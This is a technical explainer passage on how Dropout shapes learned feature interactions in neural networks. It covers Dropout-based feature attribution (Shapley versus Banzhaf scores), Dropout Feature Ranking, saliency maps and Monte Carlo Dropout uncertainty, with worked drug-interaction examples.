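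The first part depends on X₀ alone. The second is the pure interaction. Since sin(X₀) appears in both, it cancels when their variances are compared, and only the cosine matters:

- average of cos² = ½ + sin(2)/4 ≈ 0.727
- square of the average cosine ≈ 0.708
- share of the variance due to X₀ alone ≈ 0.708/0.727 ≈ 97%

So about 97% of the supposed pair effect is a single-input effect and 3% is an interaction. The zero-baseline terms give a similar result. Setting X₁ to zero makes its cosine 1, which changes the outcome by only about 14% if X₁ was 0.5. The third outcome has the same problem one order higher, because about 97% of its variance is a pair effect of X₀ and X₂.

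This undermines any conclusion about how Dropout affects the learning of a real three-way effect, because these data hardly contain one. The real pair effect is in the third outcome, not the second. The finding about overfitting still holds, and is arguably stronger, because in all three versions nearly all the three-way effects that the networks learned must have been spurious. The error does not affect the noise experiments or the check of the distillation method. Replacing cos(X₁) with sin(X₁) would fix the design.

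### A different measure, with larger networks

Zhang and colleagues, whose work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021, tested the same general idea independently, with image and language networks. Their measure starts from two variables, i and j, and a context, which is the set of other variables that are present:

output with i and j − output with i only − output with j only + output with neither

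For drugs A and B, this is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10. For C and D, which do not interact, it is 10 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 0. For E and F, either of which alone causes the full harm, it is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10. Zhang and colleagues average this quantity over contexts of every size to get their Shapley-based interaction. They then ignore the sign and average over pairs and images to get an overall strength.

Computing this exactly would take far too long, so they estimated it from 10 images and 80 random pairs of variables. With more than 500 samples, repeated estimates for the same images differed by less than 10%. They also divided the results by the range of each network's outputs, so that a network with larger outputs would not automatically appear to have stronger interactions.

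They trained AlexNet and several versions of VGG, two older designs for image recognition, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Networks trained with Dropout at a rate of 0.5 had weaker interactions than those trained without it. In AlexNet, the interaction strength fell from 21.7 without Dropout to 15.9 at a rate of 0.1, 8.4 at 0.5 and 3.9 at 0.9 (in units of 10⁻⁷). In VGG-11, it fell from 9.3 without Dropout to 9.2 at a rate of 0.3 and 8.0 at 0.5. A rate of 0.5 therefore reduced the interaction strength by 61% in AlexNet but only 14% in VGG-11.

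Weaker interactions did not always improve accuracy. At a Dropout rate of 0.5, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 67.5%, but VGG-11's fell from 61.9% to 60.9%. At 0.9, VGG-11 had by far its weakest interactions but an accuracy of 28.5%, so it had probably learned very little.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a language network, which they trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 reduced the interaction strength by 35% and raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%. These results extend the evidence beyond small networks and artificial data. But the researchers did not measure single-variable effects, so we can't tell from their results whether Dropout weakens interactions more than it weakens those effects.

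### Interactions and memorised examples

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether interactions are linked to overfitting. They gave 5% of the training images a wrong label and trained networks until they fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. To fit a wrong label, a network has to memorise something particular about that image. Interactions were stronger on the mislabelled images than on ordinary ones in all three datasets, by about 68% for handwritten digits, 81% for photographs of faces and 12% for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects.

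For a more direct test, the team weakened the interactions without Dropout by adding a penalty on them to the training objective. AlexNet reached 70.0% accuracy with the best penalty setting, compared with 67.5% with the best Dropout rate. VGG-11 reached 66.3% with the penalty and 61.7% with the best non-zero Dropout rate. Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy, to 64.3% for AlexNet at the highest setting. Training with the penalty also took about twice as long as with Dropout.

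This supports the view that some of the interactions in these networks caused overfitting and were not just a symptom of it. But the team had deliberately made overfitting likely by using only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. The penalty also cut interactions far more than Dropout did. In AlexNet, its best setting left an interaction strength of 0.5, compared with 8.4 under Dropout, for a gain of 2.5 percentage points. The amount of interaction in a network is evidently a poor guide to how much it overfits.

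### What the proof covers

Zhang and colleagues present these experiments as confirming a proof that Dropout weakens interactions. The proof assumes that most contributions to an interaction have the same sign. It also concerns a fixed function with some of its context masked, and does not directly show what a network learns during training.

The equations in the proof show that if Dropout keeps r of the s variables in a context, the average interaction becomes exactly that of the same function in contexts of size r. Claiming that Dropout weakens interactions therefore means claiming that they are weaker in small contexts than in large ones.

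Randomly removing inputs can create an interaction where there was none. Suppose that a third drug, G, has the same effect as E and F, so that any one of the three causes 10 units of harm and the others add nothing. For a patient who already takes G, adding E or F changes nothing, so the interaction between E and F is 0. If a mask removes G, that interaction becomes −10.

Zhang and colleagues also found that most of the interaction strength in the VGG networks they examined came from small contexts. If all the contributions for every pair had the same sign, interactions could only stay level or grow as the context got larger, so that assumption must fail for many pairs in these networks. They did find weaker interactions after training with Dropout, but the proof does not explain that result.

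### Two meanings of "order"

The dominance of small contexts also seems to conflict with the findings of Lengerich and colleagues, who report that Dropout mainly suppresses "high-order" interactions. Zhang and colleagues report that "low-order" interactions make up most of the total and that Dropout suppresses them. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups use the word "order" differently.

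Lengerich and colleagues define order as the number of variables in an effect. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain the other meaning, the number of context variables around a pair. The two definitions are related but not equivalent. A three-way effect contributes to the interaction between two of its variables only when the third is in the context, while a pair effect contributes in every context.

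The table below applies the formula to functions of 12 variables, so that each pair has up to 10 others around it. Every effect is worth 10 units, and the entries are the average interaction between two of the variables involved:

| What the effect needs | Empty context | 1 other present | 5 others present | All 10 others present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both variables in the pair | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
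| The pair and one other | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| The pair and two others | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Any one of the 12 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple pair effect, which has order 2 under Lengerich and colleagues' definition, is therefore equally strong at the lowest and highest orders under the other definition. Only the interaction in the last row of the table is stronger in small contexts than in large ones. That row describes redundancy, where many variables carry the same evidence and any one of them is enough. Redundancy is plausible in images, because one patch of fur may be enough to identify a cat, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

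Another difference is that Zhang and colleagues compare absolute strengths, while Lengerich and colleagues base their claim about selectivity on shares of the total, so both descriptions could be true of the same network. Suppose that Dropout reduces the low-order effects in a network from 100 to 60 and the high-order effects from 10 to 2. The low-order effects lose more in absolute terms, but their share of the total rises from 91% to 97%.

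### Later evidence

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) qualifies this picture without directly testing it. It reports that networks tend to favour low-order and high-order interactions and underuse those in between, so it is less safe to assume that small contexts dominate in general. For Dropout itself, the paper cites the earlier theory that Dropout suppresses high-order interactions.

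*Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) might look like counter-evidence. It compares pairs of small classifiers that differ only in whether they use Dropout at a rate of 0.5. It measures total correlation, the amount of information a group of variables share. Total correlation was higher in deeper layers with or without Dropout, and Dropout strengthened this trend in the later layers. A likely reason is that networks trained with Dropout duplicate information, so it still gets through when a unit is dropped.

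But units can be correlated without interacting, as with drugs C and D. If the next layer only adds two duplicate units together, they do not interact. Dropout can therefore make units more alike while making the network less dependent on any particular combination of them.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either team's experiments. AdaptInfer, a group that publishes research software, hosts the code for the experiments by Lengerich and colleagues, so other researchers could rerun them. The most useful addition would be a test with a real interaction of known size, built from features that average zero. Training networks on it at several Dropout rates, then measuring them with Dropout off, would show how much of the interaction each rate removes. Varying the width of the hidden layers would also help, since the bias from Activation Dropout had nearly disappeared at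 128 units.

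## Why do Dropout-based attributions undervalue features that act together?

Lengerich and colleagues urge caution about explanations based on Dropout, citing one method that ranks input features and another that highlights the important parts of an image. They add that the bias is present "both during estimation and inference". For feature attribution, these are separate problems, one arising while a network learns and the other when someone runs it with masks.

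Suppose a network has correctly learned that drugs A and B together cause 10 units of harm, and that neither causes any alone. An analyst who scores the drugs at inference by dropping inputs at random may still give them too little credit, because the predicted harm disappears whenever either drug is missing.

The estimation problem is in the network. In the one-weight model, training with Input Dropout at a rate of 0.5 shrinks the predicted harm from 10 units to 2.5. Even a perfect attribution method would then report a small effect for A and B, because the network no longer predicts the full harm. The explanation would describe the network accurately but understate the harm the drugs cause.

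### A feature's average contribution

To score a feature with random masks, an analyst compares the average output on passes that keep the feature with the average on passes that drop it. The zero-baseline terms give the result directly, because adding feature i to a pass adds every term that contains i and whose other inputs are already there. A term of size k has k − 1 other inputs, so with unscaled masks

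average contribution of i = Σ (1-p)^(|T|−1) · t(T)

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain i. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derive the same formula for players who join a coalition independently of one another. (They write p for the probability that a player joins, which corresponds to the keep rate.) They also show that this number is the feature's coefficient in the weighted sum of features that best fits the outputs, if each mask counts in proportion to its probability. An analyst who fits a linear model to a large number of Dropout passes will therefore get the same scores.

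The exponent is k − 1, not k, because the feature gets credit only on passes where it is present, so the bias is milder than the survival probabilities alone suggest. At a rate of 0.5, drug A scores 10 × 0.5 = 5, and so does drug C, which causes 5 units of harm by itself. The two pairs of drugs get identical scores, and each pair's scores add up to the correct 10 units, so random masks at this rate don't undervalue features that act in pairs.

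Dropout-based attributions undervalue features more when they act together in larger groups. The Shapley value, the usual standard of comparison, splits each interaction term equally, so each member of a group of k features receives 1/k of the term, as Behnam (2026) notes in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*.

The Banzhaf value is a later alternative, originally a measure of voting power. It averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features, weighting each subset equally. *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026) proves that if an effect appears only when k players (here, features) are all present, each gets 2^(1−k) of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that Dropout at a rate of 0.5 samples subsets with the same probabilities as the Banzhaf value, so scores from Dropout at this rate are estimates of Banzhaf values.

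| Features that must all be present (k) | Shapley share | Share at rate 0.1 | Share at rate 0.5 (Banzhaf) | Rate at which masks match Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | any |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 81% | 25% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 25% | 73% | 12.5% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 20% | 66% | 6.25% | 0.33 |

Random masks give each feature in the group more than an equal share of the joint effect when the Dropout rate is below the value in the last column, and less when it is above. Whether Dropout undervalues a joint effect therefore depends on the rate and on the standard of comparison. Random masks always give each feature less than removing one feature at a time does, because that method gives every feature in the group the full effect.

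### A ranking that flips

Take a network that computes

f = x₁ + 5·x₂·x₃·x₄·x₅

and an input where all five features equal 1. The output is 6, of which x₁ supplies 1 and the other four supply 5 together. These are the scores under different methods:

| Method | x₁ | Each of x₂ to x₅ | Sum of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only that feature | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| Random masks, rate 0.1 | 1 | 3.65 | 15.6 |
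| Shapley value | 1 | 1.25 | 6 |
| Random masks, rate 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| Random masks, rate 0.7 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Add the feature to an empty input | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score of x₁ never changes. The score of x₂ is 5(1-p)³, which drops below 1 when p passes about 0.41. For the same network and input, an analyst who uses a rate of 0.4 will report that x₁ is the least important of the five features, and one who uses 0.5 will report that it is the most important.

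The table also shows that the Dropout rate changes what the score measures. At a rate near 0, nearly all the other features are present, so the score measures what the output loses without the feature. At a rate near 1, nearly all the others are missing, so it measures what the feature can do alone. Each row correctly answers a different question. A hospital that wants to stop taking one of five measurements should look at the first row, where losing any of x₂ to x₅ is five times as bad as losing x₁. If it can take only one measurement, x₁ is the only one worth taking. A Dropout score at 0.5 measures how much a feature adds when a coin toss has decided whether each of the others is available, which few people have in mind when they ask which features matter.

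Features that can replace each other behave the opposite way, as with drugs E and F, either of which causes the full 10 units of harm. With random masks at dropout rate p, the average contribution of E is 10 − 10(1-p), or 10p. Each drug therefore gets 1 unit at a rate of 0.1 and 5 units, its Shapley value, at 0.5. Removing either drug alone changes nothing, so single removal gives both a score of zero, although together they cause all of the harm. This is an advantage of dropping many features at once, and a reason not to replace it with single removal.

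The Dropout rate can even reverse the sign of an interaction. Marichal and Mathonet work out the case of a majority vote among three players. A medical equivalent is an alarm that goes off if at least two of three tests are positive. Suppose all three are. The interaction between two of the tests, averaged over whether the third is present, is 1 minus twice the keep rate. At a Dropout rate of 0.9, it is +0.8, because the third test is usually missing and the alarm then goes off only if both of the others are present. At a rate of 0.1, it is −0.8, because the third test is usually present and either of the others is then enough. At 0.5, the two cases cancel and the tests appear not to interact.

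### How good a standard is the Shapley value?

Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with every feature missing. Banzhaf scores generally don't, according to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026). In the five-feature example, they add up to 3.5 of the 6 units. Zhang and colleagues prefer interactions based on the Shapley value because it is the only rule whose scores always add up to the full difference and that also has three other properties that seem reasonable.

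Disagreeing with Shapley values isn't always an error. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that Shapley attributions are sensitive to correlations between features, can conflict with intuitions about cause, and assign misleading importance for some kinds of model. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) describes feature attribution as one of the most popular applications of Banzhaf values in explainable AI, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* reports that they often rank features much as Shapley values do in practice. The five-feature example was built to make the two disagree. Their rankings should be similar when a network has mostly learned effects of one or two features, since the two rules treat those effects identically.

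An analyst can estimate Shapley values from random masks. Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley value is the average of these scores over all Dropout rates from 0 to 1, with the same rate for every feature. So the analyst can draw a new rate uniformly from 0 to 1 for each mask, run the network with that mask both with and without the feature, and average the differences. The runs are paired because, if the analyst merely pooled all the passes, those that kept the feature would tend to have lower Dropout rates and so keep more of the other features too.

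Keeping the same number of features on every pass is a worse idea. Behnam studies AI agents that retrieve stored memories and asks which memories' values can be worked out from records of past successes and failures. If the agent always retrieves exactly k memories, adding the same amount to every memory's value and subtracting k times that amount from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged, so no number of records can determine the values. The same argument applies to features if an analyst always keeps, for example, exactly 20 of 40. Ordinary Dropout avoids this problem because the number of features kept varies from pass to pass.

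Scaled masks, which divide the surviving inputs by 1-p, would change the scores again. If the function is an exact product, this scaling cancels the factor (1-p)^(k−1). At a rate of 0.5, x₂ then scores 10 and x₁ scores 2, the same 5 to 1 ratio as with single removal. But this holds only if the network still behaves like a product when its inputs are enlarged.

### Learning a rate for each feature

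All the scores so far use the same Dropout rate for every feature. In *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017) learn a separate rate for each feature from data. They had medicine and biology in mind, where measurements are expensive and a doctor may want to know which few tests would be nearly as accurate as the full set.

1. Start from a trained network and keep its weights fixed.
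2. Give each feature j a keep rate qⱼ and set all of these to 0.5. (Chang and colleagues call this number the dropout rate, but in their formulas it is the probability of keeping the feature.)
3. Draw masks using these rates, run the network on the masked training data, and calculate the loss: the usual prediction error plus a penalty λ for every feature that a mask keeps.
4. Adjust the keep rates to reduce the loss, and repeat.
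5. Rank the features by their final keep rates.

Dropping a feature that the network needs raises the error, so that feature should end up with a high keep rate. Keeping a useless feature only adds to the penalty, so its keep rate should fall. Cross-validation, which tests settings on data held back from the fitting, determines λ, the strength of the penalty. In a hospital dataset, a strong penalty removed most of the features, and a very weak one removed none.

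Step 4 has a technical obstacle. Training works by asking how a small change in a number would alter the loss, but a mask entry is either 0 or 1 and can't change slightly. Chang and colleagues replace each entry with a value from the Concrete distribution, a smooth imitation of a coin toss:

z = sigmoid( [log q − log(1−q) + log u − log(1−u)] / t )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function squeezes any number into that range, and t is a "temperature" set to 0.1. If q is 0.5 and u is 0.6, z is about 0.98, so the feature is almost fully kept. At this keep rate, only about 11% of draws give a z between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest are close to 0 or 1, yet z now changes smoothly with q.

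### When the method discards a joint effect

The method searches for a good set of features rather than just reporting the average contributions from the previous sections. But it starts with every feature missing half the time, which can put joint effects at a disadvantage. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes squared error, independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network that has learned the outcome exactly.

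Suppose part of the outcome is b times the product of k features. If a mask drops any of them, the whole product becomes zero and the average squared error rises by b². The part of the loss that involves these features is therefore

b²·(1 − q₁q₂…qₖ) + λ·(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ)

Raising q₁ slightly reduces the error at a rate of b²·q₂…qₖ and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. With every keep rate at 0.5, raising q₁ pays only if

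b² > 2^(k−1) · λ

If b² is above the threshold, the k keep rates rise together until they reach 1, because each increase makes further increases more worthwhile. If b² is below the threshold, they fall together to 0. By comparison, keeping all k features for good adds kλ to the objective and removes b² from it, so it is worthwhile whenever b² exceeds kλ.

| Features in the product (k) | b² needed to be kept from a start at 0.5 | b² at which keeping them lowers the loss |
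|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | λ |
| 2 | 2λ | 2λ |
| 3 | 4λ | 3λ |
| 4 | 8λ | 4λ |
| 5 | 16λ | 5λ |

The method handles single features and pairs correctly, but not a product of four features with b² = 6λ. Keeping all four would reduce the loss from 6λ to 4λ. But at the start, for any one feature, the other three are all present on only one pass in eight. Keeping that feature therefore appears to reduce the error by only 0.75λ, less than the penalty of λ for keeping it, so the method drops all four.

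In practice, the method is less prone to this than the calculation implies. Chang and colleagues start the penalty at zero and raise it gradually, over 30 rounds of training in their experiments. While the penalty is low, the keep rates of all useful features can rise. If the four rates have reached 0.8 by the time the full penalty applies, the threshold falls from 8λ to about 2λ.

The ranking can be right even when the threshold is not met. In the simulation with pairs described below, Chang and colleagues list a penalty of λ = 1. No pair there has a b² above 1, so by this calculation the keep rates of every pair should fall toward zero. The ranking was still nearly perfect, presumably because the keep rates of stronger pairs fall more slowly and the method ranks features by their final keep rates. But the same factor also affects how fast the rates fall. At the start, the push to keep the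 features in a four-way product is only as strong as for a single-feature effect with an eighth of its b², so the features could still be ranked in the wrong order.

### What the simulations tested

Chang and colleagues generated 10,000 samples with 40 random features, of which only the first 20 affected the outcome. In one dataset, the outcome was a sum of single features. In the other, it was a sum of ten products of two features each. Random noise switched some of the terms off more often than others, so that importance declined steadily from the first term to the last. They then compared each method's ranking with the true one using the Spearman coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. These are the average results for the dataset with products:

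| Method | All 40 features | The 20 that matter | The top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout Feature Ranking | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.949 |
| Replace one feature with its mean | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.949 |
| Shuffle one feature | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.949 |
| Random forest | 0.904 | 0.983 | 0.885 |
| LASSO | −0.073 | −0.129 | 0.190 |

LASSO fits a weighted sum of single features, so it can't detect a product of two independent features with mean zero. Dropout Feature Ranking can therefore detect interactions. Its scores may understate how well it did. The two features in a product are equally important, and the irrelevant features are all equally unimportant. If the true ranking counts these as ties, a ranking without ties can't reach 1, and the highest possible scores are about 0.935, 0.996 and 0.949. The method got the top five exactly right.

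So did both of the simpler methods that alter one feature at a time. The simulation could not have revealed a bias against higher orders, because all the effects in each dataset had the same order. If random masks shrink the effect of every pair by the same factor, the ranking of the pairs stays correct. Pairs are also the only interactions weighted fairly in the calculation above. A more revealing test would put single-feature effects and four-way products of equal variance into the same outcome and check whether the method ranks them equally.

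The tests on real data are closer to this, since real outcomes presumably mix effects of different orders. Chang and colleagues ranked the features of four datasets, including hospital records for predicting death and measurements from a particle physics experiment. They then set all but the top-ranked features to zero and measured how well the same network performed. Dropout Feature Ranking compared favourably with the other methods on all four datasets. Its lead was clearest with five or more features, but another method sometimes did better with only one or two. They conclude that it finds better combinations of features but does less well on the first few. This is encouraging for joint effects, though the test is close to what the method optimises. In a more independent test, they retrained networks on the selected features alone, and the method equalled or beat the others on the three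 datasets they tried.

On two of the four datasets, including the hospital records, ranking each feature in isolation also worked well. Interactions probably matter little there, so these datasets are a weak test of how the method handles them. Five runs on the hospital records with different random starts gave nearly the same keep rates, so the ranking is stable, but it could still be wrong because a systematic bias would appear in every run.

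### Explaining a network that Dropout has already changed

In all but one of these experiments, the networks were trained with Dropout at a rate of 0.5 in every hidden layer. The exception, on intensive care data, used Dropout on the inputs and outputs. If training with Dropout weakened some interactions, the ranking would have missed them even if it described the networks accurately. Setting features to zero in the same network could not reveal these missed interactions, and neither could retraining with Dropout.

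The two biases can also compound. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + 5·x₂·x₃·x₄·x₅, where the features are independently −1 or +1. A model with one weight for each of the two terms is trained on it with scaled Input Dropout at 0.5. By the result for the one-weight model, it learns 0.5·x₁ + 0.31·x₂·x₃·x₄·x₅. For an input of all ones, removing one feature at a time gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.31. These scores describe the model correctly, but they already rank the two features wrongly for the data. Scoring the same model with random masks at 0.5 lowers x₂ to 0.04 and leaves x₁ at 0.5. x₁ then appears about 13 times as important as x₂, even though removing x₂ matters five times as much as removing x₁ in the data.

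This example uses Input Dropout at a high rate. For wide networks with Dropout only in their hidden layers, the evidence for a training bias is much weaker, and errors more likely come from the scoring method.

### Saliency maps and unnatural inputs

The other method that Lengerich and colleagues cite, variational dropout saliency maps, applies learned dropout rates to images. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter to a classifier's decision. The team that introduced these maps developed the idea further in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018). The method gives each pixel its own rate, starting at 0.5, and adjusts the rates separately for each image. The final rates form the map.

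The team compared finding the smallest region whose removal most reduces the classifier's confidence in the class with finding the smallest region that is enough to support the class when everything outside it is missing. These goals give different results for features that act together. If a decision needs both A and B, removing either one destroys it, so the smallest region to delete contains only one of them, and the other gets no credit. The smallest supporting region contains both. If either E or F is enough for the decision, the smallest region to delete contains both, while the smallest supporting region contains only one.

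The team found more spurious patches in the maps based on deletion. They suspect that deletion is too easy because many changes to an image can make one of the 999 other classes more likely. They used the supporting region for their remaining experiments.

Both goals require a replacement for the missing pixels. Earlier methods used grey, blurred or randomly coloured patches, which produce images unlike any in the classifier's training data. Its output may then depend more on how it handles strange images than on what it uses in normal ones. Tables of patient data have the same problem. A blood pressure of zero implies that the patient is dead, and replacing a four-year-old's weight with the average for all patients produces a child who weighs as much as an adult. Removing one feature at a time creates some unrealistic cases like these, but Dropout at 0.5 replaces about half the features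 at once, so nearly every pass may involve an unrealistic case.

The team filled the gaps using a generative model, a network that produces plausible content based on the surrounding pixels. In a test on 1,971 images, the best of these models left less of the map outside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object. In another test, on 1,533 images, replacing pixels in order of importance lowered the classifier's confidence after fewer replacements than with the older methods. The second test used the same generative model to replace the pixels, which could favour maps made with it, but maps made with two other generative models also beat those made with cruder fill-ins. The first test assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If it relies on the background, an accurate map should fall outside the box.

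Realistic filling can also make an important feature look unimportant when that feature can be guessed from its neighbours. If a mask hides a dog's ear, the model that fills the gap may draw another ear, and the classifier's confidence will hardly change even if it relies on ears.

Filling in missing features with a generative model does not remove the disadvantage of joint effects either. If the features are independent, the remaining ones contain no information about the missing ones, so the model can do no better than draw a typical value at random. A product of k features with mean zero then averages zero whenever any of them is missing, just as it does when missing features are set to zero. The average contribution of each feature still shrinks by a factor of (1-p)^(k−1), even though the network now receives only plausible inputs.

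## Why does Monte Carlo Dropout report different uncertainty for joint effects?

Feature scores depend on how the average output changes when a mask removes an input, while Monte Carlo Dropout uses the spread of the outputs. For a prediction that needs several inputs, that spread can be wide even if the network has learned the right answer.

Lengerich and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They trained networks to predict the product of k uncorrelated Bernoulli variables, each equal to 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only if all k variables are 1. They generated enough data for the networks to learn the outcome for every k. They then measured uncertainty both by the variance of the predictions across Dropout masks and by the bootstrap, which trains several networks on random resamples of the data and checks how much they disagree.

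The bootstrap showed confident predictions for every k. With Dropout, the model for k = 1 was "barely affected", but the model for k = 4 was "ambivalent". Lengerich and colleagues conclude that Dropout's bias against interactions also distorts measures of confidence.

They plot the results but give no variances, sample sizes or network details in the text. They also don't specify whether they applied Dropout to inputs or hidden units, or whether they had also trained the networks with it. The abstract of the 2022 conference version adds no numbers. However, a short calculation shows when to expect such a result.

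### A function with nothing left to learn

Take a function that multiplies k inputs, and suppose that all of them equal 1. The correct output is 1, and since the function is known exactly, there is nothing to be uncertain about. With unscaled masks, the output is 1 if every input survives and 0 otherwise, so

mean = (1-p)ᵏ

variance = (1-p)ᵏ · [1 − (1-p)ᵏ]

With scaled masks, the output is 1/(1-p)ᵏ if every input survives. The mean is then 1, and

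variance = 1/(1-p)ᵏ − 1

| Inputs multiplied (k) | Unscaled, rate 0.1: mean | Variance | Unscaled, rate 0.5: mean | Variance | Scaled, rate 0.1: variance | Scaled, rate 0.5: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 15 |

At a Dropout rate of 0.1, unscaled masks produce the pattern that Lengerich and colleagues describe. The average prediction stays close to 1 for k = 1 but drops to 0.66 for k = 4, with more than twice the variance.

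At a rate of 0.5, the variance instead falls from 0.25 at k = 1 to 0.06 at k = 4, because nearly all the passes then give the same wrong answer. For k = 4, the mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the correct answer is almost four standard deviations from the mean, compared with one for k = 1. An analyst who compared the error bars would put more trust in the four-input prediction, even though it is much further from the correct answer.

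The variance of an output that is either 0 or 1 is highest when both are equally likely. With unscaled masks, the variance rises with k as long as all k inputs are kept together on more than half of the passes, and then falls. It peaks at k = 7 for a dropout rate of 0.1, at k = 3 for 0.2 and at k = 1 for 0.5. So Dropout exaggerates the uncertainty of joint effects at low rates, but not always at high ones.

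With scaled masks, the variance always rises with k for a fixed function, but training with the same masks changes this. In the one-weight model, scaled Input Dropout shrinks the learned weight to (1-p)ᵏ of its correct value. This exactly cancels the enlargement on passes where every input survives, so the outputs are either correct or zero, as with unscaled masks. Scaling therefore doesn't prevent a low variance around a badly wrong mean if Input Dropout is on in both training and prediction.

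These figures all assume that every input is 1. If any input is already 0, the product is 0 whatever the mask removes, so the variance is zero. If each variable is 1 half the time, this happens in half of the cases for k = 1 and in 15 out of 16 for k = 4. With unscaled masks at a rate of 0.1, the variance averaged over all cases therefore falls from 0.045 for k = 1 to 0.014 for k = 4. An average over a whole test set could hide the fact that the variance rises in the cases where the joint effect is present.

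The reported uncertainty also depends on what zero stands for. If a database recorded the absence of each input instead of its presence, the case with all k inputs present would be a row of zeros. Masks could not change that row, so the reported uncertainty would be zero at any Dropout rate. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves the related result that, in networks with one hidden layer and Dropout on the inputs, the variance at the all-zero input cannot exceed the variance at certain other points, however little data there is near zero.

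### Equal evidence, unequal error bars

The three pairs of drugs from earlier sections show the same problem in predictions of equal size. Suppose that a network has learned the effects of all three pairs correctly from equal numbers of patients. With Dropout off, it predicts 10 units for a patient on any of the pairs. These are the means and standard deviations with unscaled Input Dropout:

| Drugs taken | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.7 |
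|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both needed) | 8.1 ± 3.9 | 2.5 ± 4.3 | 0.9 ± 2.9 |
| C and D (separate effects) | 9.0 ± 2.1 | 5.0 ± 3.5 | 3.0 ± 3.2 |
| E and F (either is enough) | 9.9 ± 1.0 | 7.5 ± 4.3 | 5.1 ± 5.0 |

If the hospital asks a doctor to review its most uncertain predictions first, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.7 changes the first patient reviewed from the one on A and B to the one on E and F, even though the network, the patients and the evidence stay the same.

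The zero-baseline terms also give the variance for any function with unscaled masks:

variance = Σ t(S) · t(T) · [ (1-p)^|S∪T| − (1-p)^(|S|+|T|) ]

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of sets S and T, including each set paired with itself, and |S∪T| is the number of different inputs in the two sets. If the sets have no input in common, the bracket is zero, so the variances of separate effects add up. For C and D at a rate of 0.1, the 5 units of harm from each drug add 2.25 to the variance, for a total of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.1.

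For a trained network, the formula contains only the terms of the network's function and the Dropout rate. The training data affect the uncertainty only through the function the network has learned, so two predictions that the data support equally well can get different uncertainties. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) shows where the spread comes from by calculating means and variances layer by layer. In its method, only Dropout layers create uncertainty, and they do so even when their inputs have no variance.

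### Do joint effects deserve more uncertainty?

One could reply that joint effects are harder to learn, so a good measure ought to report more uncertainty about them. Lengerich and colleagues give reasons for this difficulty. As the order of an interaction increases, there are more possible interactions, the variance of each estimate rises, and the real effects probably get weaker.

When data are limited, there is good reason to be less sure about a four-way effect, because fewer examples combine all four factors. Suppose a study has 160 patients and each of four drugs is taken by half of them, independently. About 80 take any particular drug, but only about 10 take all four. If the outcomes are equally noisy in both groups, the average outcome for the smaller group has a standard error about 2.8 times as large.

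With 1.6 million patients, the ratio is still 2.8, but both standard errors are 100 times smaller, too small to matter for most purposes. The spread under Dropout does not follow this pattern. For the product function with unscaled masks, the standard deviation for k = 4 is 1.6 times that for k = 1 at a dropout rate of 0.1, and about half of it at a rate of 0.5. With scaled masks at a rate of 0.5, it is 3.9 times as large. One could choose a rate that gives a ratio of 2.8, but the agreement would be a coincidence, and the size of the spread would still be wrong for most sample sizes.

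If the data had been too scarce to determine the four-way product, networks trained on different bootstrap resamples should have given different estimates of it. The bootstrap uncertainty was low, so a shortage of data does not explain the extra uncertainty under Dropout.

The comparison doesn't show that the bootstrap measures uncertainty well in general, because resampling can't reveal an error that all the networks share, such as one caused by an unsuitable structure. The task was also unusually easy to cover with data, since four binary variables have only 16 combinations. Twenty-five binary features have about 33.5 million, and a network has to make predictions for combinations it has never seen. More uncertainty about joint effects could be justified there, although that wouldn't make the amount Dropout reports correct.

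The experiment also does not show how much of the difference comes from training with Dropout and how much from leaving it on during prediction. To separate the two, researchers could train networks with and without Dropout and evaluate each with masks on and off. They could repeat this with less data to see whether the variance across masks tracks real errors when a joint effect is hard to learn.

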